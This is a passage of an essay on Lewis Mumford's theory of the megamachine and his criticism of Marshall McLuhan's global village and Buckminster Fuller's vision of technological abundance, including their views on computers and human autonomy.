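# Lewis Mumford's Criticism of Marshall McLuhan, Buckminster Fuller and Teilhard de Chardin

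## Mumford's case against the megamachine

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American writer on cities, architecture and technology. He reviewed architecture for *The New Yorker* for more than thirty years, won the National Book Award for *The City in History* and never earned a college degree, as Eugene Halton recounts in *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*. According to the jacket of Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine*, he was experimenting with amateur radio at thirteen and chose a technical high school because he wanted to become an electrical engineer.

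Mumford published *The Myth of the Machine* in two volumes, in 1967 and 1970. In the second, *The Pentagon of Power*, he attacked several thinkers who welcomed a planet unified by technology. Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian literary scholar, held that electronic media were turning the world into a "global village". Buckminster Fuller, an American designer, held that good design and computers could provide plenty for everyone. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, believed that humanity was forming a layer of thought around the Earth, the noosphere. Mumford's complaints against them differed, but all rested on his theory of what he called the megamachine.

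### From hope to alarm

Mumford had once been fairly hopeful about technology himself. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he divided modern history into three ages. Aaron Sachs's *Back to the Neotechnic Future* summarises them as a modest "eotechnic" age of grist mills, a destructive "paleotechnic" age of mines and heavy industry, and a "neotechnic" age, just beginning, of distributed energy, lighter materials and environmental balance. Mumford blamed people for the damage. "The machine itself makes no demands and holds out no promises", he wrote in the introduction, in a passage reprinted in *Choice and the Machine* (2014) on the blog The Frailest Thing. He thought people who took the trouble to understand the machine could make it serve human purposes again.

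Mumford's son Geddes died on the Italian front in 1944, and a year later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Zachary Loeb attributes much of Mumford's growing pessimism to these two events. By 1959 Mumford was calling his 1934 book "something of a museum piece", and he said he had been quite wrong to think, when he wrote it, that faith in the machine was weakening.

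Mumford (1964) set out his new position in the essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, which argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small in scale, and weak but durable. It runs mostly on human skill and animal energy, and even where it uses machines, the craftsman or farmer stays in charge. Authoritarian technics is centralised and enormously productive, and it began with the first kings, around the fourth millennium BC. Mumford thought that authoritarian technics was about to wipe out democratic technics, and with it people's autonomy, by which he meant their power to direct their own lives and keep the final decision over their tools.

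This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Mumford still blamed people, as he had in 1934. In the same essay he attributed the danger to human compulsions older than the wheel and denied that it came from any particular discovery or electronic invention. He had changed his forecast, and he no longer believed that newer and cleaner machinery would improve matters without a change in who controlled it.

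### The work army of the pyramid age

*The First Megamachine*, a 1966 essay, presents the historical half of Mumford's case and begins with a puzzle about the Great Pyramid at Giza. Its base is 755 feet square, yet the lengths of the sides differ by less than eight inches, and the slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. The builders had sledges, levers and ramps, but no wheel or pulley. Mumford argued that they did have a machine, which archaeologists had overlooked because all its parts were human.

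Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, more or less, as a set of resistant parts with specialised functions that transmits motion and does work under human control. Mumford argued that a drafted labour army fits this definition once its commanders have reduced each man's task to a few prescribed movements. He estimated the army at 100,000 men, or roughly 10,000 horsepower.

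Besides labourers, the megamachine needed a bureaucracy, because the king's orders had to reach gangs far out of earshot. Scribes, stewards and overseers passed commands down the line without altering them. A priesthood kept the calendar, watched the stars and vouched for the king's divinity. It guarded this knowledge, since people who could check the priests' predictions would soon have stopped thinking them infallible. Anyone who disobeyed faced torture, mutilation or death. Even so, Mumford thought the megamachine lasted only while everybody accepted the royal command as beyond challenge. When a king lost a war, or his subjects grew sceptical, it broke up much as a beaten army does.

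A megamachine is a centrally commanded organisation in which people, and later devices, work as standardised parts. The Egyptian evidence for it is weakest on the workers. Mumford described them as obedient to the letter and without initiative, men who would have felt at home on an assembly line. He knew that they had painted gang names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks, but he made little of it. The University of Houston radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity interprets the same marks as signs of pride. One crew carved a joke about how drunk the king was, and a foreman recorded that his men went home full of bread and beer. The series also gives a smaller workforce, of some 4,000 men on a busy day, in perhaps 200 gangs of about twenty. Cheerful gangs could still be components of a megamachine, but men who signed their stones and made fun of the king kept more of their individuality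 than Mumford's theory allows.

Mumford thought the megamachine's longest-lived product was belief in the "myth of the machine". In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) defined this myth as the notion that the megamachine was "absolutely irresistible" and, for anyone who did not oppose it, "ultimately beneficent". He thought both rulers and ruled still believed it.

### The modern version and its five sides

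Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, insisted that the Egyptians had possessed every component of the modern megamachine "in fact or in dream", and that technology had made the dreams practicable. In his account, European kings first concentrated power in themselves, and the impersonal state then took over all the powers they had claimed and added more. Conscription brought back the drafted army, and the First World War put scientists and scholars at the service of governments. The atomic bomb project completed the megamachine's reassembly, with a wartime American president in place of the king and a secret circle of scientists in place of the priests.

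Mumford emphasised war, or the constant threat of it, because it gave otherwise independent institutions a reason to act as one. He counted thirty-five billion dollars of American spending on atomic energy in twenty years, and over fifty billion a year on the Cold War, and he traced the resulting web of control from airfields and bomb factories into the universities. He used the term "megatechnics" for the large, centralised technology that such a system builds to increase its power and output. The modern megamachine also needed less coercion than its predecessors, because it could offer the "megatechnic bribe", a share in material plenty for those who did not question the system that supplied it.

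The title of the 1970 volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, puns on the headquarters of the American military. The five sides of Mumford's pentagon are politics, power in the physical sense of energy, productivity, profit and publicity. Mumford argued that each strengthens the others. For example, a government pays for a moon rocket, the rocket consumes energy on a huge scale, factories expand to build it, contractors profit, and the televised launch helps persuade voters to pay for the next one. This cycle can continue without anyone planning it. Eric Hobsbawm, who reviewed the book for *The New York Review of Books*, found its vocabulary ponderous and its argument often sensible.

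Because the megamachine covers a pharaoh's labour levy, Stalin's Russia and the American atomic programme, the concept hardly accounts for elections, courts and the freedom to resign from one's job. Mumford was aware of this objection but dismissed it. In the 1967 volume, he wrote that constitutional government by "consensus" had only made rulers more absolute, because nobody "recognized" dissent. That is hard to accept from Mumford in particular, since *The New Yorker* serialised much of his argument about the megamachine and the Book-of-the-Month Club made *The Pentagon of Power* a main selection, as Loeb records.

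### Extend or replace

In *The Pentagon of Power* (p. 195), Mumford judged a machine by whether people use it to extend human capabilities or to "contract, eliminate, or replace human functions". In the first case the user "still exercises authority" and does so for his or her own ends, while in the second the machine is in charge and the human being is surplus. McLuhan copied the passage into an unpublished essay of 1973, and it survives in the extracts in McLuhan's New Sciences' *McLuhan on Mumford 1* (2025).

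Mumford had already given a good example in 1964. In 1962 the automatic controls malfunctioned on the capsule of John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, and he escaped the danger by flying it himself. According to Mumford, who relished the words, Glenn climbed out saying, "Now let man take over!" The capsule passes the test when Glenn is at the controls, because it takes him where his body alone could never go and he decides which way it points. It fails if it runs automatically and he has no means of intervening. So the test applies to an arrangement between people and a device, not to the device alone. It also allows automation, so Glenn could have left the automatic system running all day, provided that he could switch it off and knew how to fly.

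Mumford's wording has a flaw, though, apart from McLuhan's complaint that the distinction was wishful. It treats whether a machine replaces a human function and whether it reduces anyone's authority as one question. A water pump replaces people carrying buckets without reducing anyone's authority, so it fails the first test but passes the second. The question about authority is the better one, and Mumford relied on it when he came to computers.

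### Computers

*The Pentagon of Power* has two main passages on computers, both of which Loeb quotes at length. The first (pages 188–191) is much more measured than the second. Mumford admired the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, for his concern with human autonomy, and shared his worry that technicians would come to see only the parts of the world that a computer could process. He thought that enthusiasts overrated computers, but that a computer was useful so long as the people using it kept "their own heads", examined the programming and reserved "the right for ultimate decision".

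Mumford cited the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 landing as evidence that computers were overrated, but it is a poor example. The overloaded computer dropped its less urgent jobs and kept guiding the descent, and Neil Armstrong used its help to steer past a field of boulders. By Mumford's own test, that looks more like an extension of human powers than a failure.

In the second passage (pages 273–275), Mumford gives the new megamachine a "Central Computer" as its final decision-maker. He also calls the computer "the Eye of the reinstated Sun God", from which nobody can hide a secret and which would miss "no action, no conversation, and possibly in time no dream". He expected "the total destruction of autonomy" to follow. Mumford wrote this in the age of mainframes, and Loeb finds that it fits Google, Facebook and the American National Security Agency better than much later writing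 does. Loeb has a strong case on the collection of data. But rival companies and rival governments hold the records, not a single Central Computer, and even Loeb treats the technology giants as parts of a larger system. A complete record of what people do is also not enough to control them. Someone has to use it against them, and whether anyone can depends on law and politics as well as machinery.

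Mumford made two further claims that are easy to confuse. The first was that the computer is a "closed" system, able to carry out its program but unable to invent a new one from scratch, whereas the human mind is "open". Later evidence has weakened this claim. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the count could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, as it does on a suitably scaled square grid. Mathematicians had worked on the question for eighty years when an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

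A defender could correctly answer that the model was still running software that people had written and trained. But if a closed system can settle a question that no open mind had been able to settle, the word "closed" no longer marks the limit Mumford intended. He might have argued instead about purpose, saying that the machine did not care about the answer, but that is a different claim and would not restore his claim about invention.

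The other claim, about who keeps the final decision, does not depend on computers being dull. Glenn's autopilot was a stupid machine and failed Mumford's test, while the clever machine in the Erdős case passed because the nine mathematicians checked the argument and could have rejected it. But the two claims are connected, because Mumford also wanted people to scrutinise the programming, which assumes that they are able to. Reviewers who cannot follow a machine's reasoning can still reject its conclusion, but they have no good grounds for doing so.

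### Belief and withdrawal

Some critics have called Mumford a technological determinist, someone who thinks that technology develops by its own logic and pulls society along. Gregory Morgan Swer's *Technics and (para)praxis* (2004) argues that he was closer to a voluntarist, for whom the human mind starts technical change, sustains it and can stop it. Mumford's own words support this reading. He called the 1964 essay a warning and expressly not a prediction, and he wrote that the computer-dominated future, "though possible, is not determined". In his history of Egypt, the first megamachine collapsed when people stopped believing in the king, which suggests that a loss of belief could also bring down the present one. Near the end of *The Pentagon of Power* (page 433), he recommended "quiet acts of mental and physical withdrawal".

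The historian Rosalind Williams thought Mumford's call to withdraw from the megamachine was naive. She agreed that the myth was empty, but "the systems themselves are quite real", and people who see through the myth still have to live among them. Robert Casillo asked where anyone could withdraw to, now that the megamachine is everywhere. Swer replies that Mumford meant withdrawal only as a first step, after which people would form a new shared picture of the world (an "idolum") and rebuild their surroundings to match. On this view, they would not need to destroy the megamachine, because no one would want to run it.

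Swer has Mumford right, I think it is fair to say on the texts, but Williams's difficulty remains.

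## McLuhan's global village and Mumford's objections

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) taught English at the University of Toronto and became a celebrity in the 1960s with his books about media. General Motors paid him to explain that cars were a thing of the past, according to the introduction to an interview in Playboy (1969). Strate (2004), in *A Media Ecology Review*, traces the phrase "global village" to McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962). McLuhan used it for a world in which electronic media make everyone present to everyone else at once, an idea Mumford called a humbug.

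### McLuhan's case

In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan treated every technology as an "extension" of some part of the human being. The wheel extends the foot, clothing the skin, and electric media the whole central nervous system. His phrase "the medium is the message" meant roughly that a technology changes a society mainly through the scale and speed it introduces, and much less through the particular uses people find for it. His best example is the electric light. A lamp can illuminate brain surgery or a night baseball game, but the larger change is that people can now do either after dark.

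David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcasting company RCA, had said that whether technologies are good or bad depends on how people use them. McLuhan replied that the same could be said of the smallpox virus. The comparison is a little unfair, since smallpox has hardly any good uses, but the example of the lamp is enough to make his point. He added that people seldom notice such changes, because each extension numbs the faculty it extends. He compared them to Narcissus, who in McLuhan's version of the myth did not realise that the face in the water was his own.

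On this basis McLuhan divided history by which sense was dominant. Before writing, people relied mainly on hearing and lived in close groups where nobody knew much more than anybody else. The phonetic alphabet made sight dominant, and printing completed the change. A reader can sit alone with a book and form a private point of view, and McLuhan thought this habit produced the detached individual, who can act without emotional involvement, as a surgeon must. He also thought print led to nationalism, because readers came to see their language as uniform, and to the assembly line, because printed books were the first mass-produced goods.

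The argument about print is the best-supported part of McLuhan's history. Strate reports that the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein was sceptical of it at first but confirmed it in a two-volume study of 1979, though David Kaufer and Kathleen Carley later judged the changes more gradual than she had.

McLuhan argued that electric media were undoing the effects of print. In a 1960 television remark quoted in Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, he said that everything about these media pointed "in the direction of tribal man, and away from individual man". He thought this change also had a moral side, because a society with television could no longer keep black Americans or teenagers at a distance. They were, he said, "now involved in our lives, as we in theirs".

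McLuhan's explanation of how television produces this involvement is much weaker. He told Playboy that the picture was so coarse that viewers had to complete it themselves from a few dozen of its millions of dots, and that this effort drew them in. If he were right, high-definition television should have made viewers more detached, but there is little sign that it did.

### Strangers in the village

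Mumford discusses McLuhan mainly on pages 293–298 of *The Pentagon of Power*, and *Mumford on McLuhan*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, collects the chief passages. His simplest objection is that people who can reach each other instantly do not necessarily understand each other. He wrote that real communication is possible only between people who share a common culture, and he called it "an electronic illusion" to suppose that anyone could throw off such limits. This is too strict as a general rule, since two chess players with no common language can have an excellent game. But they would find it much harder to settle a quarrel between their families, which villagers have to do all the time.

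McLuhan's answer was that he had never expected the global village to be harmonious. He told Playboy that it made "maximum disagreement" inevitable, and that conflict was as normal in it as love and harmony. On another occasion he called it more divisive than nationalism and full of spite and envy, and added that he did not approve of it and was only saying that people lived in it. He expected the loss of old identities to cause a great deal of violence. In the Playboy interview he also predicted that the United States would break up into small states, said that Quebec was in the first stages of a war of independence, and called the ballot box obsolescent. Quebec had some terrorism and then voted against separation in 1980 and 1995.

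So Mumford's objection does not apply to what McLuhan says about conflict. But later in the interview, McLuhan imagined computers translating every language and then making language unnecessary, which could create "a perpetuity of collective harmony and peace". Mumford is right about that forecast, because people can understand each other's words perfectly and still be hostile.

### Books and tribes

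Mumford was much angrier about McLuhan's view of books. He accused McLuhan of looking forward to total illiteracy, in which the only permanent record would be kept in a computer and open only to people the authorities admitted. He wrote that the Nazi book burnings were "relatively innocent" compared with this, since they destroyed only a token number of the world's books. He feared the loss of mankind's "diffused, multi-brained collective memory", which survives because so many people hold pieces of it independently.

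McLuhan had not proposed this. Mumford's evidence was McLuhan's sentence about being able "to transfer the entire show to the memory of a computer". In McLuhan's book, that sentence extends the poet Mallarmé's remark that the world exists to end in a book, and is followed by a joke about a radio listener drowning in weather reports. McLuhan told Playboy that schools could combine literate and electric culture if they would only admit that an electric culture existed.

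The passage has lasted well, however, as a warning about records. In 2009 Amazon discovered that a seller lacked the rights to some electronic copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and deleted them remotely from its customers' reading devices. It refunded the money, but a bookseller could not have taken back paperbacks from customers' homes. Electronic texts are easy to copy, though, and a file that thousands of people keep on their own machines is harder to destroy than a small printing. The danger comes from having only one keeper, whatever the records are made of. Mumford worried about this too, but he was wrong to blame McLuhan for it.

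Mumford was also wrong about McLuhan's view of tribes. He objected that tribal cultures guard permanence, and that the fluid, fleeting communication McLuhan attributed to them would have destroyed them. Mumford was right about tribes themselves. The classicist Eric Havelock, whose work Strate summarises, argued that the Greeks before writing stored their knowledge in Homer's verse and taught it by having people memorise the songs. But McLuhan knew this scholarship. He began *The Gutenberg Galaxy* by acknowledging his debt to Milman Parry, whose research on oral poetry Havelock used. In 1969 he told *Playboy* that a tribe "desperately strives" to keep its shared rituals permanent, and that oral societies are far more stable than literate ones.

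McLuhan's example of such a society was Egypt under the pharaohs, where Mumford had found the first megamachine. Egypt is a strange choice for an oral culture, because its state depended on scribes. McLuhan also said that the new electronic tribe would contain endless diversity but "few if any rebels who challenge the tribe itself". Mumford could have made a much better objection by accusing McLuhan of promising too much permanence.

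### Whether anyone can refuse

Mumford argued that if technology is part of the body, nobody can separate from it, and autonomy disappears. He quoted McLuhan's remark that media "are put out before they are thought out" and took it as a confession. He also quoted McLuhan's statement that people who have leased their eyes, ears and nerves to private interests "don't really have any rights left", inserting "read 'autonomy'" after "rights". He admitted that the statement might be a warning, but thought that for McLuhan it led to "unconditional surrender".

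Mumford quoted McLuhan selectively. Just before the remark about media, McLuhan had written, "We can, if we choose, think things out before we put them out." Just after the sentence about rights, he compared the lease to giving one company a monopoly of the earth's atmosphere, so he was clearly not recommending it. McLuhan also raised the possibility of postponing a new technology indefinitely. He suggested breaking universities into small autonomous colleges to counter the centralising habits of the past, and cited Mumford's own account of the New England town as a precedent for such resistance.

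But McLuhan thought individuals could do very little about new media. He wrote that there was "no way of refusing to comply" with the changes television makes in the senses. He told Playboy that one person is helpless against a new environment, that only society as a whole could respond, and that no society had ever known enough to manage it. His comparison of media to the body exaggerates this helplessness. People can take off spectacles, which extend the eye, and they can leave a television off, though they will still live among neighbours who watch it and under politicians who perform for it. Individuals therefore cannot escape all of television's effects, as McLuhan argued, but Mumford was right that "part of our bodies" is a poor description of the set.

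### Rebel or servant

Mumford thought that McLuhan's young admirers mistook him for a rebel against regimentation when he was glorifying the system that regimented them. On page 293 Mumford warned of an electronic "anti-megamachine" that would spread disorder and ignorance, and on page 296 he accused McLuhan of offering an up-to-date megamachine. These claims seem to conflict, but Mumford connected them on page 298. He wrote that the scattered farming peoples of the preliterate world had been easy prey for conquerors, and that an electronic village would put everyone in the same position. People who have no records and live from one sensation to the next cannot organise against whoever runs the network.

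The Playboy interview contains the best evidence for this charge. McLuhan said that computers could already programme "the sensory life of whole populations" for their benefit. Planners might cut Italian television by five hours during an election so that people would read newspapers, or give Venezuela an extra twenty-five hours to calm a public that radio had stirred up the month before. The interviewer asked how this differed from brainwashing. McLuhan conceded that it could be brainwashing "or far worse", but he thought the alarm was useless. He compared it to fearing that municipal lighting would stop people from adjusting each lamp to taste.

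Deciding what Italians read before an election is different from lighting a street. Somebody would have to judge what the Venezuelans needed and how calm they ought to be. McLuhan didn't name who would do this, and said only that the content of the programming was "in our own hands". Mumford's accusation is justified here, because his theory was about this arrangement, in which a few people at the centre adjust everybody else.

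### "Utter human docility"

On pages 338–339, Mumford offers his most damaging quotation from McLuhan as proof of the real nature of electronic control. McLuhan had written on page 57 of *Understanding Media* that electromagnetic technology "requires utter human docility and quiescence of meditation". He added that this befitted a creature that now wore its brain outside its skull, and that man must serve electric technology with the same "servo-mechanistic fidelity" he had given his canoe and his typography. Mumford concluded that McLuhan wanted to bring back the compulsions of the Pyramid Age.

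A servomechanism is a device that continually adjusts itself to a signal, as power steering follows the driver's hands. McLuhan had explained his use of the word eleven pages earlier, where he called an Indian the servomechanism of his canoe and an executive the servomechanism of his clock. He wrote that people must serve their tools in this way "to use them at all". So the "must" on page 57 states a condition of use, just as anyone who wants to stay upright in a canoe has to respond to how it moves. He did not think the condition was a happy one, since his first example of a human servomechanism was Narcissus, numb beside the pool. On page 51 he offered his book as a way to reduce conflict through "an increase of human autonomy", and on page 68 he warned about leasing our nerves to corporations.

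Still, Mumford's reading has some basis. The sentence about docility doesn't include "if you want to use it", and "befits" sounds like approval. In his introduction McLuhan also professed a faith in "the ultimate harmony of all being". On balance he was describing docility, and he warned about its consequences elsewhere in the book, but he wrote the passage with so little feeling that a reader who saw only that passage would probably take it for advice.

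Calling a canoeist the servomechanism of his canoe is also a bad description. An utterly docile canoeist would soon capsize, because paddling takes skill and attention, and the paddler chooses where to go. In McLuhan's sense, John Glenn was the servomechanism of his space capsule both when the automatic controls flew it and when he took over, so the term does not distinguish between the two, and that difference mattered to Mumford. A canoeist can also go ashore. McLuhan recognized this, for he wrote in the next sentence that earlier technologies were partial whereas the electric kind is "total and inclusive". This gave him reason for more alarm than he expressed in his writing.

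### Who said it first

Mumford also disputed McLuhan's reputation as the prophet of the electronic age. On page 296 he presented pages from his own *Technics and Civilization* and said that they diminished the claims of priority made for McLuhan "thirty years later". In 1934 he had observed that the telegraph, telephone, radio and television were bringing back the immediate exchange of face-to-face talk over any distance, and that closer contact could create more friction.

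The claim is partly fair. *Understanding Media* cites Mumford for the idea that a walled city is an extension of the skin, and McLuhan later acknowledged a debt to Mumford's *The Culture of Cities*. McLuhan's theory that print and television rearrange the senses draws much less on Mumford.

The American communication scholar James Carey compared the two men in *McLuhan and Mumford: The Roots of Modern Media Analysis* (1981). In its opening paragraph, reprinted in the bibliography Spectres of McLuhan, he noted that McLuhan had cited Mumford in all his important publications and that Mumford had recently given McLuhan "considerable and often savage space". Carey thought their relationship was more ambiguous than this suggests, and he saw in both men some of the pitfalls of thinking about electrical communication.

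The dispute is ambiguous partly because Mumford and McLuhan had exchanged positions on technology. Mumford had lost his early optimism. McLuhan, by his own account in Playboy, "loathed machinery" and "abominated cities" for many years, until he decided that moral outrage was sterile. By 1964 he was calling automation "integral and decentralist", which is close to what Mumford had hoped for thirty years earlier. When Mumford attacked McLuhan in 1970, he was partly arguing against views he had once held himself.

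### McLuhan's reply

In 1973 McLuhan wrote an unpublished 17-page essay in reply to Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power*. In the extracts printed in McLuhan's New Sciences, he complained that Mumford had "totally misread my supposed scorn or enthusiasm" for technology. He wrote that he found satisfaction in understanding technology's effects, and that he regarded understanding as a means of liberation rather than a commitment to what he studied.

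McLuhan had long said that he disliked change. In 1966 he declared, "I am resolutely opposed to all innovation, all change", a statement Morrison uses as an epigraph in *Marshall McLuhan*. He added that the best way to oppose a thing was to understand it and learn "where to turn off the buttons". He told Playboy that he felt "total personal dislike and dissatisfaction" about the upheaval. When Carey published an attack on the myth of an electronic revolution, McLuhan wrote to him and called him a "fearless character", according to the series editor's introduction to a collection by Carey.

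This shows that McLuhan was not a simple enthusiast, but Mumford's reading still has some basis. McLuhan ends the same Playboy interview by describing a "liberating and exhilarating world" as close at hand and saying he is grateful to have been born in time for it. He could dislike the transition to that world and still praise the world itself, which was Mumford's main target.

McLuhan's second complaint was that Mumford "has no theory of communication or change". McLuhan pointed out that Mumford ignored Harold Innis, the Canadian economic historian who had contrasted societies that wrote on stone with those that wrote on papyrus. Mumford did have a view of communication, that it depends on a shared culture, but he didn't explain how a particular medium alters the people who use it, which is a real gap in his argument. He could see who commanded a machine, but he said less about what happens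 to people when nobody in particular is commanding them, as when a family rearranges its evenings around a television.

McLuhan also rejected Mumford's distinction between extending and replacing human powers, because he thought every technology from speech to satellites brings both services and disservices. Above all, he thought Mumford was wrong to imagine that anyone could stand outside the Megamachine. He wrote in the essay that "nobody is outside the Megamachine" and that "the Megamachine is us."

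That answers Mumford's advice to withdraw, but it doesn't answer the distinction well. Glenn was about as far inside a machine as anyone could be when he took over the controls, and it still mattered that he could. McLuhan also needed to stand outside the media he studied. He told Playboy that anyone who studies media must begin by "becoming extraenvironmental", beyond the battle, and that he managed this by using the power to act without reacting, which he called "the greatest boon of literate culture". Mumford had written on page 298 that the image, the written symbol and the printed book first gave people the freedom to step back from the passing moment.

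## Fuller's promise of abundance and Mumford's objections

McLuhan never said who would adjust the television of whole countries, but Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) wanted engineers and architects to run things, with computers to settle the worst disputes. Fuller was born in the same year as Mumford and, like him, never took a degree, since Harvard expelled him twice. After a short spell in the US Navy and several failed businesses, he became famous for the geodesic dome, a light shell of triangles that needs no columns. By the 1960s he was lecturing around the world on how to keep everybody on Earth in comfort.

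### More with less

Fuller's central idea was "ephemeralization", his word for doing ever more with ever less material, energy and time. One of his examples, quoted in a 2022 review of his biography in The New York Review of Books, was that a car produces many times more horsepower per pound than a steam locomotive. Another, repeated by the radio series Hearing Voices, compares a quarter-ton communications satellite with the 175,000 tons of transatlantic cable it could replace. The comparison leaves out the rocket and the ground stations. Traffic also later moved back to cables, and glass fibres on the seabed now carry nearly all the data that crosses the oceans. Fuller backed the wrong device, but he was still right about the trend, because a glass fibre carries vastly more data than a copper wire of the same weight.

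Fuller, in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), applied the idea to human welfare. By his figures, the share of humanity living in any real health and comfort rose from less than 1 per cent at the start of the twentieth century to 44 per cent by the late 1960s, although the supply of metal per person had fallen. No government or business had planned this, and Fuller thought it was largely a by-product of weapons research. He argued that people who had achieved so much by accident could provide for everyone if they planned to. He was right that the share had risen, but his percentages are hard to check because he didn't explain how he had measured comfort.

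### Scarcity as a mistake

Fuller believed that people fought wars because they assumed there were not enough resources for everyone. He blamed this assumption on the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows faster than the food supply. Fuller thought that capitalists and Marxists had both accepted Malthus's argument and disagreed only about who deserved to survive.

Fuller saw the "Great Pirates" behind Malthus. In his account, they were secret masters of the sea who ruled the world through puppet kings, founded schools to turn clever rivals into harmless specialists, and died out between the First World War and the crash of 1929. Fuller told his readers that he was not being facetious. He had no evidence, and explained that nobody had heard of the pirates because they were secretive. The story resembles Mumford's account of Egypt's secretive priests, but Fuller concluded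 from it that politicians had only ever been stooges, so he saw little point in reforming politics.

Fuller's definition of wealth is much better than his history. He argued that real wealth is the number of days ahead for which a society can keep a given number of people alive and free. Gold is not wealth in this sense, since it would only make a billionaire on a sinking ship sink faster. Fuller then claimed that wealth can only increase, because it consists of energy, which nobody can destroy, and know-how, which only grows. This is a mistake, because energy can become less usable without being destroyed, as happens when a car burns petrol.

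Fuller knew this. In the same book he compared fossil fuels to a car battery, which should start the engine and not power the journey, and said that humanity must live on energy from sun, wind, water and tides. In a later text on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's website, he wrote that proven technology could already supply everyone this way, a claim that looks far less fanciful now than it did then.

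### Computers in place of politics

In another passage that the Buckminster Fuller Institute reproduces, Fuller recalled deciding in 1927 that humanity's basic problems of survival "could never be solved by politics". In *Utopia or Oblivion* (1969), he argued that humanity would either meet everyone's needs or die out. He compared the Earth to a spaceship on which the Americans and the Russians each held a set of flying controls while France and China each ran an engine. He wanted to abolish national sovereignty and have designers get more from each pound of the world's resources until there was plenty for all.

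In *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, Anker (2007) traces this outlook to the Navy, where Fuller admired the sense of common service and the captain's authority. Anker describes the result as an elitist world without politics, led by designers.

Computers had two jobs in this world. The first was to take over specialised work, so that people could go back to being curious about everything, as children are. Anyone who lost a job to automation would receive a fellowship for life, to do research or "just simple thinking". Fuller recommended fishing as a good time to think. He estimated that one fellow in 100,000 would make a breakthrough valuable enough to pay for all the others. He had no doubt that these steps would come within a decade.

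The second job was to end political deadlock. Fuller observed that no politician can risk giving way to an opponent, but thought that all of them could give way to a computer without losing face. He pointed out that airline passengers already trusted computers to land them at night in fog.

Fuller was shrewd about saving face, and hostile governments do sometimes accept an arbitrator for that reason. But the passengers on an aeroplane have all chosen the same destination before the computer finds the runway. Two countries that claim the same province want different outcomes, and a better computer cannot help them until they have agreed what it should aim for.

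Fuller left little room for that sort of disagreement. He called majority rule a "dictatorship of a majority" and said that true democracy meant discovering the laws of nature by experiment and accepting them unanimously. He also wrote that the opinions of people with "negatively conditioned reflexes" about his argument were "unrealistically inconsequential".

### Temko's comparison

Mumford criticized Fuller far less extensively than he criticized McLuhan. The architecture critic Allan Temko compared Mumford and Fuller in the 1968 essay "Which Guide to the Promised Land? Fuller or Mumford?", which a Croatian journal published in translation in 1971 as *Kako stići u obećanu zemlju*. Temko wrote that neither man had gone deeply into the other's work. Mumford had mentioned Fuller in only a few passages, as an ingenious maker of prefabricated buildings in the style of Jules Verne. Most of the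 case against Fuller therefore consists of Mumford's general arguments, which Temko and others have applied to Fuller.

Temko found that Fuller and Mumford had much in common. Both were generalists who hated specialisation, and both wanted a united world and thought technical civilisation was on a dangerous course. To explain their disagreement, he pointed to "The Fallacy of Systems", a chapter in Mumford's *The Conduct of Life* (1951) that Mumford had called the key to his life and philosophy. In it, Mumford argued that nobody can reduce life to a single system, and that the more faithfully people apply one, the more violence they do to life. He also argued that institutions last because of their anomalies and compromises, which system-builders despise. He preferred to borrow what was useful from several systems as circumstances required.

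Mumford was writing about capitalism, Marxism and utilitarianism, among others. Temko extended the argument to Fuller. He guessed that if Mumford had studied Fuller properly, he would have put him in a lower circle of hell with the followers of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

Temko's best evidence is Fuller's partly joking definition of man as a self-balancing biped with twenty-eight joints, thousands of pumps, 62,000 miles of capillaries and a telephone system that can run for seventy years without servicing. Temko objected that this leaves out what the machine is for, and contrasted it with Mumford's description of the brain as, among other things, a parliament, a court, a marketplace, a temple and a theatre. Mumford's list also includes a telephone exchange and a computer, so he too was willing to compare people with equipment. But most of the places he named are ones where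 people argue, judge or worship, and Fuller's definition mentions none of these activities.

Temko also presented a floating city that Fuller had designed for Japan as the successor to the Great Pyramid. The city was to be a tetrahedron two hundred storeys high and two miles long, with its own nuclear power station. Temko called the Great Pyramid the largest tetrahedron ever built, but it has a square base and so isn't a tetrahedron. The resemblance in shape doesn't show how people would live in the city. A Mumfordian would have more reason to worry about everybody there depending on one power plant and one management.

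But Temko did not take Mumford's side. He wrote that a computer is no worse in itself than an abacus, and that machines had given most Americans leisure, better health, symphony orchestras and cheap paperbacks, including Mumford's and Fuller's. He thought Mumford had failed to accept most of the inventions that free people from drudgery.

### The bribe

Mumford described a "magnificent bribe" in his 1964 essay on authoritarian technics and returned to it as the megatechnic bribe on pages 330–334 of *The Pentagon of Power*. The system offers food, housing, transport, medicine and entertainment on a scale that only the rich used to enjoy. In return, people must want only what it supplies and accept all of it, in the quantities the system requires them to consume. Mumford compared the consumer to a Strasbourg goose, which farmers force-feed to fatten its liver.

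Fuller's offer is at least as generous. He promised everyone a high standard of living and the free use of 99.9 per cent of their waking hours. But he did not ask anyone to consume to excess. He disliked waste, gave up owning cars after his fifty-fourth, and complained that the world's beds were empty two-thirds of the time. His fellowships came with no duties either. They would probably increase autonomy in one important respect, since people who don't need a job to eat are freer to refuse an employer's demands. Mumford could hardly object to that, because he had proposed a guaranteed basic livelihood, which he called "basic communism", in *Technics and Civilization*.

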